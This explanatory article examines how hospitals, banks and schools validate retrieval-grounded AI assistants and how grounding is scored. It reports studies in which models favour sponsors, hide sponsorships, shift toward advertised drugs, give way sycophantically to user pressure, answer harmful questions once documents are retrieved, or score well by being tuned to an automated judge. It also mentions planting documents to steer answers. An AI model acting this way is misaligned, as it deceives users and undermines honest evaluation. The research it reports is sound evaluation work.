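# How medicine, banking and schools validate AI assistants that answer from documents, and what alignment can learn

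## What is a retrieval-grounded assistant, and what does it mean to validate one?

A retrieval-grounded assistant is a question-answering product that searches a collection of documents, its corpus, and uses a language model to write an answer from the passages it finds. A doctor might use one to consult clinical guidelines, a bank clerk to look up lending rules, and a pupil to get help with a textbook. This method is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a term that Patrick Lewis and colleagues introduced in 2020. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the research since then, calls it the default way to give a model knowledge it did not get from training.

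Hospitals, banks and schools have had to work out when such an assistant is good enough to use with real patients, savers and pupils. Their answers are also relevant to AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend, because an assistant can get every fact right and still pursue the wrong aim.

### One question, step by step

In an invented case, a hospital doctor has a 78-year-old patient with an irregular heartbeat and weak kidneys, and asks the assistant which blood thinner to start and at what dose. The hospital bought the assistant from a software vendor. The vendor pays a model developer, a company that trains large language models, for access to the model.

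Much of the answer depends on work that other people did before the doctor asked a question. Publishers (medical societies, journals, drug makers) wrote the documents and decide when to revise them. The vendor chose which documents to license and load. The hospital added private material, such as its prescribing protocols and the list of drugs its pharmacy stocks. If all of them left a document out, the assistant cannot find it. Tang and colleagues point out that this holds even in designs that let the model decide what to search for, because someone else has already fixed the collection it searches.

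The vendor also controls indexing, the preparation of the documents for search. Its software turns each document into plain text and cuts the text into passages, or chunks. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a practical version of this step, in which the software cuts at sentence or section boundaries, lets neighbouring chunks overlap a little, and keeps headings, dates and authors attached. Cutting at a fixed length is fast and predictable, but it can separate a dosing table from the footnote that lowers the dose for patients with weak kidneys, and a later search may then return the table alone. The software stores the chunks in a keyword index and also as embeddings, which are lists of numbers computed so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers.

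When the doctor submits the question, the software may first rewrite it, for example from "blood thinner" to "anticoagulant, atrial fibrillation, renal impairment". It may also send the question to the model without searching. The vendor usually sets these rules, and mistakes in them are hard to find afterwards because, as Tang and colleagues observe, a bad rewrite or a skipped search still produces an answer, but a weaker one, with no sign of which step weakened it.

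The search runs against both indexes. Keyword search is safer for exact strings such as a drug's name, while embeddings can match "blood thinner" to a passage that uses only the word "anticoagulant". Since the two methods fail on different queries, many systems run both and merge the results. A reranker, usually a second model, can then score each candidate passage by reading it together with the question. This is more precise than comparing embeddings, according to *A Systematic Study of Retrieval Pipeline Design for Retrieval-Augmented Medical Question Answering* (2026). The vendor picks these components and sets how many passages to keep. It can therefore change the doctor's answer by ranking one society's guideline above another's, even if both documents stay the same.

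Next, the software puts the surviving passages into the prompt, the text that the model receives, along with the question and the vendor's standing instructions. The model writes its answer from this prompt. It can also repeat what it learned in training, because nothing in the mechanism confines it to the passages. The vendor writes the instructions, but the developer's training shapes how closely the model keeps to the passages, what it does when two of them conflict, and how readily it agrees with a hunch the doctor has revealed. A vendor that switches to the developer's next model may change all of these behaviors at once.

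The vendor's instructions can also require a citation for each claim, so that the doctor sees a link to the guideline beside the recommended dose. The link lets the doctor check the claim. It does not establish that the model took the claim from that source: Tang and colleagues warn that a citation may merely supply a reference for something the model would have written anyway. Researchers can test for this by removing the retrieved passages, or by substituting passages that contradict them, and watching whether the answer changes. (Whether the cited text supports the claim is a separate matter, which faithfulness scores measure.)

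In the last step, a person acts on the answer. The doctor reads it, perhaps opens the guideline, and writes a prescription. The hospital influences this step more than anyone involved in the earlier ones, because it decides who may use the assistant, what training they get and how much time they have for each patient.

That is the fixed version of the pipeline, where the vendor sets the order of the steps. In the agentic version, the model decides at run time whether to search, what to search for and when to stop. This gives some of the vendor's control to the model, and so partly to whoever trained it. The same steps still occur, but a tester can no longer list in advance the paths a question might take. Tang and colleagues therefore want evaluators of agentic systems to examine the evidence gathered and when the system stops searching, as well as the final answer.

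### Why institutions prefer RAG, and why the model is the wrong thing to test

A language model's training data doesn't include last week's change to a bank's lending policy or the documents the bank keeps private. The bank could train the model further on its own files, but that requires access to the model's internal parameters, which many commercial developers do not give. Further training also costs more as the files grow, and it can damage abilities the model already had. With retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the bank instead replaces a document and updates the index.

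*Deploying Large Language Models with Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Prabhune and Berndt, 2024) follows an early pilot at a company that sells IT products. Its customers ran different versions of those products, so support staff needed the answer for a particular customer's version, and they needed the company's own documents to find it. Hospitals with local protocols and schools with their own schemes of work are in much the same position.

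The other reason to use retrieval is that the assistant can cite the passage that supports its answer. A clinician or compliance officer who has to justify a decision needs that passage, and a model working from memory cannot provide it even when its answer is correct.

RAG is not always the most accurate option. When the evidence for a question fits in a single prompt, an institution can skip retrieval and give the model the full text. Tang and colleagues report that in one such comparison, the long-prompt approach scored 3.6 to 13.1% higher on average but cost much more. Institutions choose RAG as much for its lower cost, up-to-date information and checkable answers as for its accuracy.

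These benefits come from how the parts work together. An excellent model with an outdated corpus will give outdated answers, fluently and with citations. A current corpus is of little use if the system ranks the relevant page too low. A score on final answers alone does not distinguish a system that never found the evidence from one that found it and failed to use it. Prabhune and Berndt called for thorough, repeated testing of the whole system for reasons like these, and a developer's published results for its model cannot replace that testing.

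### Validation, benchmarking and compliance

Validation means gathering evidence that a system is fit for a stated use, before and during that use. The use has to be stated because an assistant fit for cardiologists may be unfit for their patients. Evidence from before launch becomes outdated as publishers revise documents and developers replace models, so validation has to continue during use.

Bank regulators define validation in the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which three federal agencies issued on 17 April to replace the 2011 guidance known as SR 11-7. The agencies describe validation as an evaluation of whether models "perform as expected", including how reliable they are and where their limits lie. They expect it generally to come before first use, with monitoring afterwards. The definition doesn't specify whose expectations count. The agencies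 add that a sound model with accurate outputs can still carry high risk if a bank misapplies or misuses it.

When several organisations control the pipeline, one of them has to answer for parts it did not build. The bank regulators recognise that a vendor may withhold its code, data or methods, but they still consider validating the bought product an important part of managing the risk. Their guidance covers conventional statistical models and excludes generative AI, but a bank that buys an assistant faces the same difficulty. In England, the Department for Education's *Generative AI* product safety standards, updated in January 2026, instead make the supplier that deals with the school responsible for assurance, even where a company further up the supply chain has to meet the standard.

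Benchmarking, by contrast, compares systems on a fixed set of questions with an agreed scoring method. Tang and colleagues found that researchers test agentic RAG almost exclusively on six public question sets. The evidence for each question is a sentence or two, the documents are public and older than the models under test, and the corpus never changes. Part of any score therefore reflects what the model remembers from training, and the score doesn't measure whether a system can keep its index current. A hospital's pharmacists would learn more about their assistant from a hundred questions on their own protocols, including some where the protocol changed last month and the old version is still in circulation.

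An assistant can also be legally compliant without being fit for its purpose, or the reverse. US federal law sets four criteria under which software that supports clinicians' decisions is not a medical device. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates drugs and medical devices, explains how it interprets them in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). The criteria concern the kind of data the software takes in, the kind of recommendation it gives, and whether a clinician can independently review the basis for that recommendation. A vendor can satisfy all four without having shown the FDA that its software's answers are right. Conversely, a school's assistant might teach fractions very well but break data protection law by reusing pupils' work.

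### Accuracy failure and value misalignment

An accuracy failure is an output that is false, unsupported or incomplete by the standard the system was built to meet. Giving the doctor the dose for healthy kidneys is an accuracy failure. If the vendor promised sourced answers, so is giving the correct dose but citing a page that does not mention it.

Value misalignment is a difference between a system's working aim and the aim that its users, or the people it affects, are entitled to expect. The working aim is whatever the system's behaviour promotes in practice, whether or not anyone intended it. It may come from the choice of documents, the ranking, the vendor's instructions or the model's training. A system can be misaligned in this way even if every statement it makes is true. Three invented cases illustrate value misalignment.

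- The maker of a blood thinner pays for the hospital's assistant. Asked about the 78-year-old, the assistant names that maker's drug, gives the right dose for weak kidneys and cites a guideline that does recommend it. The same guideline recommends an older and much cheaper drug equally, and the assistant never puts that one first.
- A saver asks a bank's assistant where to put $10,000 for twenty years. The answer describes one of the bank's own funds and correctly states its risks and its charge of 1.5% a year. The bank also sells a fund that holds the same shares for 0.2%. If the shares grow by 5% a year before charges, the saver ends up with about $19,900 in the first fund and would have had about $25,500 in the second.
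- A pupil pastes in a homework equation. The assistant solves it correctly, sets out every step and cites the right textbook page. The pupil copies the solution. The teacher had set the equation so that the pupil would practise solving it, and the pupil has practised nothing.

A fact-checker would pass all three answers. The third also shows why the definition is based on what people are entitled to expect rather than what they want, since the pupil got exactly what they asked for.

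Which of the two failures an answer counts as depends on the system's written specification. The answer about the blood thinner passes an ordinary accuracy test because the hospital's specification doesn't require the assistant to list every drug that the guideline recommends equally, with prices. If it did, the answer would be incomplete by the system's own standard, and the test could catch it.

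### Three regimes

In American medicine, the vendor first judges, before sale, whether its software meets the four criteria and so falls outside device regulation. The criteria are binding law, but the FDA's interpretation of them is nonbinding guidance. A hospital that buys non-device software decides for itself whether to use it.

In American banking, the bank decides whether a model is fit to use, generally before first using it and again when monitoring turns up problems. Federal examiners can review how the bank manages the risk. The April 2026 guidance is not enforceable and does not cover generative AI. Examiners at one agency, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), have had a separate framework for generative AI since November, *Super Intelligence* (2026), named after the agency's new term for AI.

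In England, each school or college decides which product to use, and the Department for Education expects the supplier to provide evidence that the product does what it is sold to do. The department's standards are guidance, not law, but in its training materials, *Safe use of generative AI in education* (2025), the department instructs staff always to follow them. Some of their requirements are already legal duties under data protection and equality law.

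## How can an assistant pass its accuracy tests and still serve the wrong aim?

The blood thinner, bank fund and homework equation examples are invented, but real systems have gone wrong in the same way. The wrong aim can come from the target the builders chose, the interests of whoever runs or funds the system, habits the model learned in training, or retrieval itself.

### A convenient target

In the 2010s many US health systems used commercial software to decide which patients with complex needs should get extra help. The software gave each patient a risk score, and those with the highest scores got the help. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) compared the scores from one widely used product with the patients' health. At the same score, Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients and showed more signs of uncontrolled illness.

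The developers had built the software to predict the cost of a patient's care, as a stand-in for how ill the patient was. Black patients had less access to care, so health systems spent less on them than on equally sick White patients. The software therefore predicted lower costs for Black patients, which the programme treated as a sign of better health. Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that this bias cut the number of Black patients picked for extra care by more than half. Removing it would have raised their share of the patients getting help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

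The usual accuracy test for a product like this compares predicted costs with actual costs, and the product did well on it. The repair therefore changed only what the software predicted. Obermeyer's team worked with the manufacturer to predict a combination of expected cost and expected health, and this removed 84% of the excess illness among Black patients at a given score.

This case predates language models and is unusually clear, because a single variable defined the whole aim, and outsiders could find and replace it. In a retrieval-grounded assistant, the aim depends on the ranking, the instructions and the model's training, but a vendor can still make the same mistake. If it tunes the ranking towards answers that doctors rate highly, it has also chosen a stand-in for the real aim, since doctors may rate an answer highly because it is quick to read or agrees with them.

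### A sponsor inside the health record

Practice Fusion, a San Francisco company, gave doctors' offices a free electronic health record. It earned part of its income from drug makers, who paid it to build clinical decision support (CDS) alerts into the software. The company admitted what it had done with one set of alerts in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts* (2020), part of a deferred prosecution agreement.

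The sponsor sold extended-release opioids, long-acting painkillers that carry a greater risk of overdose and death than short-acting ones. The court papers do not name the sponsor, but Reuters identified it as Purdue Pharma, according to Bloomberg Law's *Opioid Case Spotlights Use of AI for Health-Care Fraud* (2020). Doctors had become wary of opioids and were prescribing lower doses, and Practice Fusion offered to counteract this. Its staff calculated that alerts about pain would bring the drug maker 2,777 more patients and between $8.5 million and $11.3 million in extra revenue, and one of them told colleagues to keep the expected return out of the written proposal. Under a contract that took effect in March 2016, the drug maker agreed to pay $815,100 for the alerts and $144,600 for an analysis of past data, with the money coming from its marketing department.

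The alerts went live that July. One prompted the doctor to record a pain score. Another suggested a longer questionnaire for patients with chronic pain, or with two scores of four or more out of ten in the past three months. If the pain persisted, a further alert called for a treatment plan and offered a menu of treatments. The menu listed opioids, including extended-release ones, on an equal footing with physical therapy and ordinary painkillers. The drug maker's marketers had asked for the extended-release option. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had just published guidelines in which it advised doctors to prefer non-opioid treatment for chronic pain and, if they did start opioids, to begin with short-acting ones. Staff at both companies read these guidelines while they designed the alerts, but left the recommendations out.

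The alerts appeared about 230 million times before they ended in spring 2019. Doctors who received them prescribed extended-release opioids at a higher rate than doctors who did not. It's unclear how much of that difference the alerts caused, because doctors who treat more pain would also see more pain alerts. But the two companies had designed the alerts to raise prescribing, and in December 2016 Practice Fusion reported to its sponsor that prescriptions were shifting as intended.

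A tester who checked the alerts against their design would have passed them, because they appeared for the intended patients and everything on the menu was a real treatment for pain. A reviewer who compared the menu with the CDC guidelines would have objected to it, so a better accuracy test could have caught part of the fault, but it could not have revealed who had asked for the menu or why. Jamie Weisman, a dermatologist near Atlanta who had used the software for five years, learned of the arrangement only in the week the settlement became public, according to the Los Angeles Times' *In secret deal with drugmaker, health-records tool pushed opioids to doctors* (2020).

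Practice Fusion agreed to pay $145 million, which the U.S. Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $145 Million* breaks down into more than $26 million in criminal fines and forfeiture and about $118.6 million in civil settlements. The civil part also covered thirteen other sponsored alerts, for which the government's claims remain allegations. As a further condition, an independent organisation had to review and approve any sponsored alert before the company could switch it on.

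### How today's assistants handle sponsors

OpenEvidence, the most widely used medical assistant in the United States, answers clinicians' questions from the medical literature. It is free for doctors and sells advertising. A study in the medical journal *JAMA*, summarised in the iamedicale blog's *OpenEvidence* (2026), counted 271 million questions from more than 950,000 US clinicians between January 2024 and June 2026. Three of the study's authors work for the company. *OpenEvidence rolls out free EHR integration for US hospitals* (Hughes, 2026) reports that on 3 December the company offered to integrate its assistant with every US hospital's health records for free.

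OpenEvidence promises that advertisers "cannot and will never be able to influence" its answers. It says that the systems that answer questions and display advertisements are fully unconnected, and it labels the advertisements. If this is accurate, the arrangement differs from Practice Fusion's in the most important way, because the opioid maker's staff edited Practice Fusion's clinical content itself. But OpenEvidence's policy includes no audit or test result that a hospital could use to confirm the separation, and the company reserves the right to change the policy at any time.

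Separate systems can still put an advertisement next to the answer. EBSCO's *Are physicians easy prey?* cites the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors' rule that journals should not sell advertisements meant to appear beside editorial content on the same product. EBSCO says some AI tools for clinicians now place advertisements this way. EBSCO sells a competing reference service by subscription, so it also has an interest in the argument, but the journal editors' rule is independent of both companies.

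A high accuracy score doesn't show whether an assistant serves the right aim. Bruce (2026) reports in *OpenEvidence's new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark* that in September an OpenEvidence model became the first to score 100% on MedQA, a set of questions in the style of medical licensing exams. Each exam question has one right option and no sponsor, so a model could score 100% and still favour an advertiser whenever two drugs were equally acceptable. Finding out whether any deployed assistant does this would require a different kind of test.

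### Experiments with a conflict of interest

In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 23 language models as travel assistants. The operator's instructions encouraged but did not require each model to favour sponsoring airlines. A user then asked for help choosing between a sponsored flight and a comparable one at about half the price. Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so 83% of the time, GPT-5.1 50% and Claude 4.5 Opus 28%. On average, the models recommended it more often to users who seemed well off (64%) than to those who seemed poor (49%).

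The models rarely stated anything false about the flights, so a fact-checker would have found few errors, but they did leave out information. In another version, the user asked to book with a particular unsponsored airline, and the models sometimes raised a sponsored alternative anyway. GPT-5.1 then failed to disclose the sponsorship 89% of the time and Claude 4.5 Opus 98% of the time, even though it had been among the more user-friendly models in the first test. A buyer who tested only for biased recommendations would have missed these omissions.

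In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) repeated the work on ten openly available models and two older OpenAI models. The ten open models recommended the sponsored flight 46.9% of the time on average. In a harsher scenario, a user in financial distress asked for help while the operator's instructions promoted payday lenders, and both OpenAI models promoted the loans in every one of 200 trials. When the flight customers first asked for a neutral comparison table, sponsored recommendations fell to 1.0% in the ten open models and to zero in the two OpenAI models. The models evidently had what they needed to serve the customer, and the sponsor's instruction changed how they used it. But few bank customers would know to ask for the table, and Maier and colleagues do not expect comparison shopping to protect the borrower in distress.

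In the experiment closest to the hospital's case, Mahmud Omar and colleagues at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai gave 12 models 33 clinical cases written by physicians, either alone or just after a real, clearly labelled drug advertisement. Shryock (2026), in *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads*, reports that the models chose the advertised drug in 35% of responses without the advertisement and in 47.6% with it. The shift often happened among treatments that were all clinically appropriate, which makes it harder to notice than a flight at twice the price. The advertisements did not clearly push the models towards bad drugs or unsupported supplements. When the models explained their choice in their own words, they mentioned the advertisement in only 29.9% of responses. Omar said the effect "could be easy to miss in typical research evaluations".

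*ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude* (2026), also from the iamedicale blog, found that the advertisement's effect varied by model. It shifted the three Gemini models by more than 20 percentage points and OpenAI's models by 3 to 18, but had no clear effect on the three most advanced Claude models. A hospital would therefore need to test the model it has bought to know whether the advertisement influences it. The setup was simpler than a real product, with one advertisement placed directly in the prompt. An assistant whose advertising never enters the prompt, as OpenEvidence describes its own, would not be exposed to this particular effect.

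Omar's team did not measure whether prescriptions changed. The best evidence on what people do comes from book shopping. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Ribeiro (2026) secretly marked a fifth of an e-book catalogue as sponsored and had 2,012 participants pick a book through either a search engine or a conversational assistant. Assistants that actively promoted the sponsored titles nearly tripled how often people chose them. Whether the participants lost anything is less clear. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) points out that the two groups did not differ significantly when Salvi and colleagues offered them a dollar in place of the book. Choosing a free e-book is also a low-stakes decision, and nobody has shown that the effect is as large for a pension or a prescription.

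### The habit of agreeing

A model can drift from the user's interest even without a sponsor. Developers train models partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people tend to like being agreed with. One result is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of truth or the user's interest. *MedPRESS* (2026) cites an early 2023 measurement in which researchers simply asked models "Are you sure?". The models reversed 46% of their answers, and their accuracy fell by 17%.

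Medicine now has harder tests. In *SycoEval-EM* (2026), simulated emergency patients pressed 19 models for care that the guidelines advise against, over 1,425 encounters. Some models never gave in, while at least one gave in every time. A model's size, release date and score on standard medical exams did not consistently predict how often it gave in. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok-3-mini each followed the guidelines in all 75 encounters, even though they were instructed to show empathy.

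A sycophantic model can pass a static exam because nobody argues with it during the exam. *When Correct Beliefs Collapse* (2026) describes a test in which a model first reaches the correct diagnosis and then faces social pressure over several turns. The researchers record whether the model abandons the diagnosis even though it still has the knowledge to get it right.

In hospitals, the pressure can be subtler and come from the doctor. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) tested models on the same cases alone, with an expert clinician's diagnosis and plan, or with poor-quality suggestions. The clinician's input steered the models toward both accurate and harmful recommendations. This habit is hard to train away because a good assistant should take account of what the doctor has noticed, and a rule against changing its answer would discard useful information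 along with the bad hunches. The doctor is entitled to a second opinion that doesn't depend on whether they have shared their own.

Sycophancy is also a less clear case of value misalignment than sponsorship. When a model drops a correct diagnosis to agree with a doctor, its new answer is usually false, and a fact-checker who saw it would object. But the model makes this error only with users who already lean towards the wrong answer, and they are the least likely to check. When a pupil proudly shows a tutoring assistant a weak essay, the reply may contain nothing false and simply praise the two good paragraphs warmly. England's standards for school products address flattery for this reason. Most published measurements cover cases like the doctor's, although the pupil's is harder to catch.

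### What retrieval does to a model's refusals

Developers train models to refuse some requests and usually test those refusals on the model alone. *RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (An, Zhang and Dredze, 2025), a study by researchers working mainly at the financial data company Bloomberg, examined how those refusals change when the same model answers from documents. The researchers put 5,592 harmful questions to eleven models, first without retrieval and then with the five best-matching paragraphs from English Wikipedia. A separate model built to recognise unsafe text judged the answers.

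Eight of the eleven models behaved markedly differently with retrieval, mostly for the worse. Llama-3-8B gave unsafe answers to 0.3% of the questions without retrieval and 9.2% with it. Without retrieval it had lapses in seven of sixteen risk categories, among them tailored financial advice and unauthorised legal advice, and with retrieval it had lapses in all sixteen. Claude 3.5 Sonnet stayed very safe in both conditions.

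Harmful documents explain only some of the unsafe replies. An and colleagues judged that 94.7% of the sets of retrieved paragraphs contained no harmful answer. When Llama-3-8B was given these safe sets, 7.9% of its replies were still unsafe. Sometimes the model put harmless material to harmful use, such as by turning a passage on how police track vehicles with GPS into advice on evading pursuit. At other times it added knowledge from its training, despite instructions to use only the documents. An and colleagues suspect that requests to summarise sources look different from the requests developers use to train models to refuse.

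A later test, *RAG-Safety-Bench*, supports some of this. Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) chose the documents themselves instead of using a search engine. Five open models answered harmful questions with no documents, with a document that contained the answer, with documents on the same topic that lacked it, and with unrelated documents. All five gave the most unsafe replies when the document contained the answer. With same-topic documents that lacked it, three models fell back to about their usual rate of unsafe replies or below, one rose slightly above it, and only Qwen-2.5-7B became clearly less safe. The models were safest with unrelated documents, which counts against the idea that a longer prompt alone weakens refusals.

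The claim that safe documents make safe models unsafe therefore holds for some models and not for others. The studies' results may differ partly because of what counted as safe. An and colleagues marked a paragraph as unsafe only if two automated judges agreed, which could have let through some paragraphs containing usable answers. Both teams agree that a safety result for the model alone does not carry over to the model with documents, which is the point that matters most to a buyer. The open models in both studies are small or old by the standards of late 2026, and Indira Saravanan and Fraser left out commercial models because the questions would have broken the providers' terms of use.

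An ordinary accuracy test would count this problem as evidence that retrieval works. Indira Saravanan and Fraser also scored whether each reply to a harmful question was correct. For Qwen-2.5-7B, the share of correct replies rose from 15.9% without documents to 82.9% with the answer in the prompt.

Someone who manages to add a document to the corpus, or to a website that the assistant searches, may also be able to deliberately steer answers on the document's topic toward their own aim. An assistant that follows its sources closely will repeat the planted claim and cite the document, so the answer will pass a test of whether the sources support it.

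### Are these just badly written specifications?

A sceptic could say that all of these cases are accuracy failures, which the tests missed because somebody wrote the standard badly. The health-risk software, for example, would have failed its tests if its developers had promised that it would predict illness.

This is largely true, because what counts as an accuracy failure depends on the specification. Obermeyer and colleagues fixed most of the bias they found by changing the algorithm's prediction target. Someone who discovers a wrong aim can often write a test for it, and an institution that buys an assistant should want that test written down.

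Practice Fusion's contract required both companies to follow national evidence-based guidelines and not to encourage use of the drug maker's own products. But according to notes from a planning call, success meant more prescriptions for the drug maker's medicines. The alerts breached the contract's standard, so a sceptic may still call them an accuracy failure. Better wording would not have helped, though, because the people who decided whether the alerts met the standard expected to profit from them.

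The drug advertisements are a harder case for the sceptic. If the guidelines allow three drugs and the assistant recommends one of them, that answer is correct with or without the advertisement, however detailed the marking scheme. The fault exists only in the difference between the answers given with advertisements and those given without. A hospital can require that there be no difference, and Omar's team recommends testing models with and without promotional content, but such a test has no answer key. Instead, the tester changes something that should not matter and compares the system's answers before and after. The same design works for sycophancy, where the tester varies the hunch that the user reveals, and for refusals, where the tester adds and removes the documents.

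The sceptic is right that these faults can be written into a specification, but mistaken in thinking that checking each answer more carefully would find them all. Even the paired test can detect only the influences its designer thought of. A hospital that tests for advertising will not notice that its vendor ranks one society's guidelines higher because they cost less to license, unless someone asks how the vendor makes its money.

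## How is grounding measured, and what can a perfect score hide?

The usual scores for a retrieval-grounded assistant measure its grounding, meaning how well the search finds the evidence and how closely the answer keeps to it. Each score is a fraction, so its value depends on what the tester counts in the denominator.

### Scoring the search

Retrieval precision is the fraction of the passages returned by the search that are relevant. Retrieval recall is the fraction of all the relevant passages in the corpus that the search returned. Suppose the hospital's assistant returns ten passages about blood thinners, four of which are relevant to the doctor's question, and the corpus contains eight relevant passages. Its precision is 4/10 and its recall is 4/8.

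Recall is harder to measure because someone has to know what the search missed. In *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025) used reference answers to 200 medical questions to list the statements that a correct answer must contain. Medical experts checked the 16 passages that a standard medical search returned for each question. Only 22% of the passages supported any required statement, and for 31% of the questions none of the 16 did. Together, the passages covered 33% of the required statements.

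Few institutions can pay for that much expert time (the study took 80,502 judgements), so many testers use a language model instead. *Ragas* (Es, James and colleagues, 2023), a set of automated measures, has a model copy out the retrieved sentences that could help answer the question. Its context relevance score is the number of copied sentences divided by the total number retrieved. A low score means the search returned a lot of irrelevant text, but the score does not measure what is missing from the retrieved text.

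### Scoring the answer

Faithfulness is the fraction of an answer's claims that the retrieved passages support. Es and colleagues compute it by prompting a model twice. First, the model breaks each sentence of the answer into short statements. Then, given those statements and the passages, it briefly explains whether the passages support each statement and gives a yes or no.

Suppose the assistant tells the doctor to start drug A, to use the reduced dose because of the patient's weak kidneys, and to repeat the kidney tests every three months. If the passages support the drug and the dose but recommend testing every six months, two of the three claims are supported and the answer scores 2/3. It would also score 2/3 if the dose were the only unsupported claim, although that mistake could do far more harm.

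In the method's first trial, human annotators picked the more faithful answer from each pair of answers to questions about 50 Wikipedia pages. The automated score agreed with them 95% of the time. The trial was easy, though, because a model had written one answer in each pair without seeing the page. Agreement on context relevance was only 70%.

Faithfulness is also different from truth. An answer can faithfully repeat a wrong passage, as the survey *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Natural Language Processing* (2024) notes. It can also be correct without support from the passage it cites. In the study by Kim and colleagues, 95.2% of GPT-4o's statements were correct when it cited an irrelevant passage, against 97.1% when it cited a relevant one.

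Citations can be scored for precision and recall. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) describes the scoring used in a public evaluation supported by the US standards agency NIST. A cited passage earns 1 if it fully supports its sentence, 0.5 if it partly does and 0 if it does not. Suppose an answer has three sentences, the first with a partly supporting citation, the second with a fully supporting one and the third with none. Precision is the total score divided by the number of citations, (0.5 + 1)/2 = 0.75. Recall is the total divided by the number of sentences, (0.5 + 1)/3 = 0.5. A vendor that reports only precision can raise its score by citing less.

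### What studies of citations have found

A reader who clicks on a citation might want to know whether the source exists, whether it supports the claim, and whether it is good enough for the decision at hand. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health misinformation, separates these questions and notes that a displayed citation often shows only that the source exists, and is not always reliable even for that.

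*Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* tested whether references about orthopaedic guidelines matched the records in PubMed, the main index of medical research. Only 49.34% were correct in every detail. The test failed references for small typing errors but passed perfect references to irrelevant papers, so the share a surgeon could use is probably lower.

SourceCheckup, a 2025 test of medical answers, checked whether the cited sources supported each statement. According to *When fluency outpaces provenance*, it found that answers with valid links were not always fully supported, even when the model used retrieval.

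Researchers at Salesforce found the same problem in public search assistants when they ran 303 queries through an audit called DeepTRACE. In the ordinary search modes, about a quarter to nearly half of the claims lacked support from their cited sources, according to the news report *AI generated search tool answers are frequently filled with errors*. For one product that writes long research reports, the figure was 97.5%. A language model did the scoring, and some experts and vendors wanted stronger validation of that approach, according to Particle.news' *Audit Finds AI Search Frequently Makes Unsupported Claims*.

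Users can't rely on a missing citation to warn them of a wrong answer either. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) compared commercial systems over 3,000 answers each. On questions that their documents covered, CustomGPT.ai gave 64 wrong answers, 98% of them with sources, and Google's Gemini gave 70, all with sources. In most of these cases, the search had found text that was on topic but didn't settle the question, and the model answered anyway.

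### Declining to answer

A grounded assistant should decline to answer a question if the corpus doesn't contain the answer. *DeclineCraft* (2026) measures this with two rates. The correct abstention rate is the share of unanswerable questions that the system declines, and the answerable attempt rate is the share of answerable questions that it tries to answer. Both are needed because a system that declined every question would score 100% on the first and 0% on the second.

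Testers can make a question unanswerable by deleting the evidence for it. *Rethinking Agentic RAG* (2026) did this for 400 questions in each of three datasets. A conventional agentic search declined to answer 76.7% of them and answered 12.8% wrongly. A design based on exact search terms declined 82.8% and got 8.3% wrong, perhaps because a failed exact search signals more clearly that the evidence is missing. Both systems answered the rest correctly without the evidence. A hospital that wants answers only from its own protocols should count those correct answers as failures, because the model may have relied on its memory, which could be out of date next time.

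Systems differ widely in how often they answer when the documents have a gap. In one set of 54 such trials in *Why RAGs Hallucinate*, Gemini answered 53 times, OpenAI's retrieval product 12 times and CustomGPT.ai 9 times. The study attributes much of the variation to each system's policy on using knowledge from training, which a vendor can change. Ability also matters. *RefusalBench* (2025) tested more than 30 models, and on tasks involving several documents, even the leading ones were right about when to refuse less than half the time. Skill at refusing did not improve consistently with skill at answering.

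Real questions are often only partly answerable. The hospital's documents might cover which blood thinner to use but not the dose for a patient with weak kidneys. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) points out that a good assistant would answer the first part and decline the second, but earlier tests give only one score per question.

### The judge's errors, and how to correct for them

Most of these scores now depend on a language model acting as judge. Thakur and colleagues compared one such judge, GPT-4o, with trained human assessors on 6,742 pairs of a sentence and its cited passage. GPT-4o and the assessors gave the same label 56% of the time. GPT-4o was more lenient, labeling 1,211 pairs as having no support, compared with 2,338 for the humans. If full support counts as 1 and partial support as 0.5, the humans' labels average 53% and GPT-4o's average 64%.

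However, the human assessors were not always right. Another person re-examined a sample of the disagreements and sided with GPT-4o more often than with the original assessor. Some assessors had missed a supporting sentence in the middle of a long passage. GPT-4o and the human assessors also ranked the competing systems in much the same order. A language-model judge may therefore be adequate for choosing between two products, but its scores may still be misleading when used to decide whether either is good enough.

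Judges have known biases besides leniency. A judge may favour text written by a model like itself, or whichever answer comes first. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) adds a superficial cue to examples that the judge got right and measures the share of verdicts that flip, called the bias sensitivity rate. Using several models as judges helps less than it might, because they can make the same mistakes.

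Developers can also tune a system to the judge that scores it. *Insider Knowledge* (2026) did this deliberately in NIST's 2025 exercises by filtering out weak citations with a procedure much like the official judge's. Its systems then scored 0.97 to 0.99 for citation support. In a related exercise with human assessors, the team's scores ranged from 0.59 to 0.80.

If the judge's error rates are known, a tester can correct the overall score. Suppose a judge passes 90% of an assistant's answers. Its sensitivity is 0.95, which means that it passes 95% of good answers, and its specificity is 0.80, which means that it fails 80% of bad answers and wrongly passes the other 20%. If θ is the true share of good answers, then:

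pass rate = 0.95 × θ + 0.20 × (1 − θ) = 0.20 + 0.75 × θ

Setting the pass rate to 0.90 and solving for θ gives:

θ = (0.90 + 0.80 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.80 − 1) = 0.70 / 0.75 ≈ 0.93

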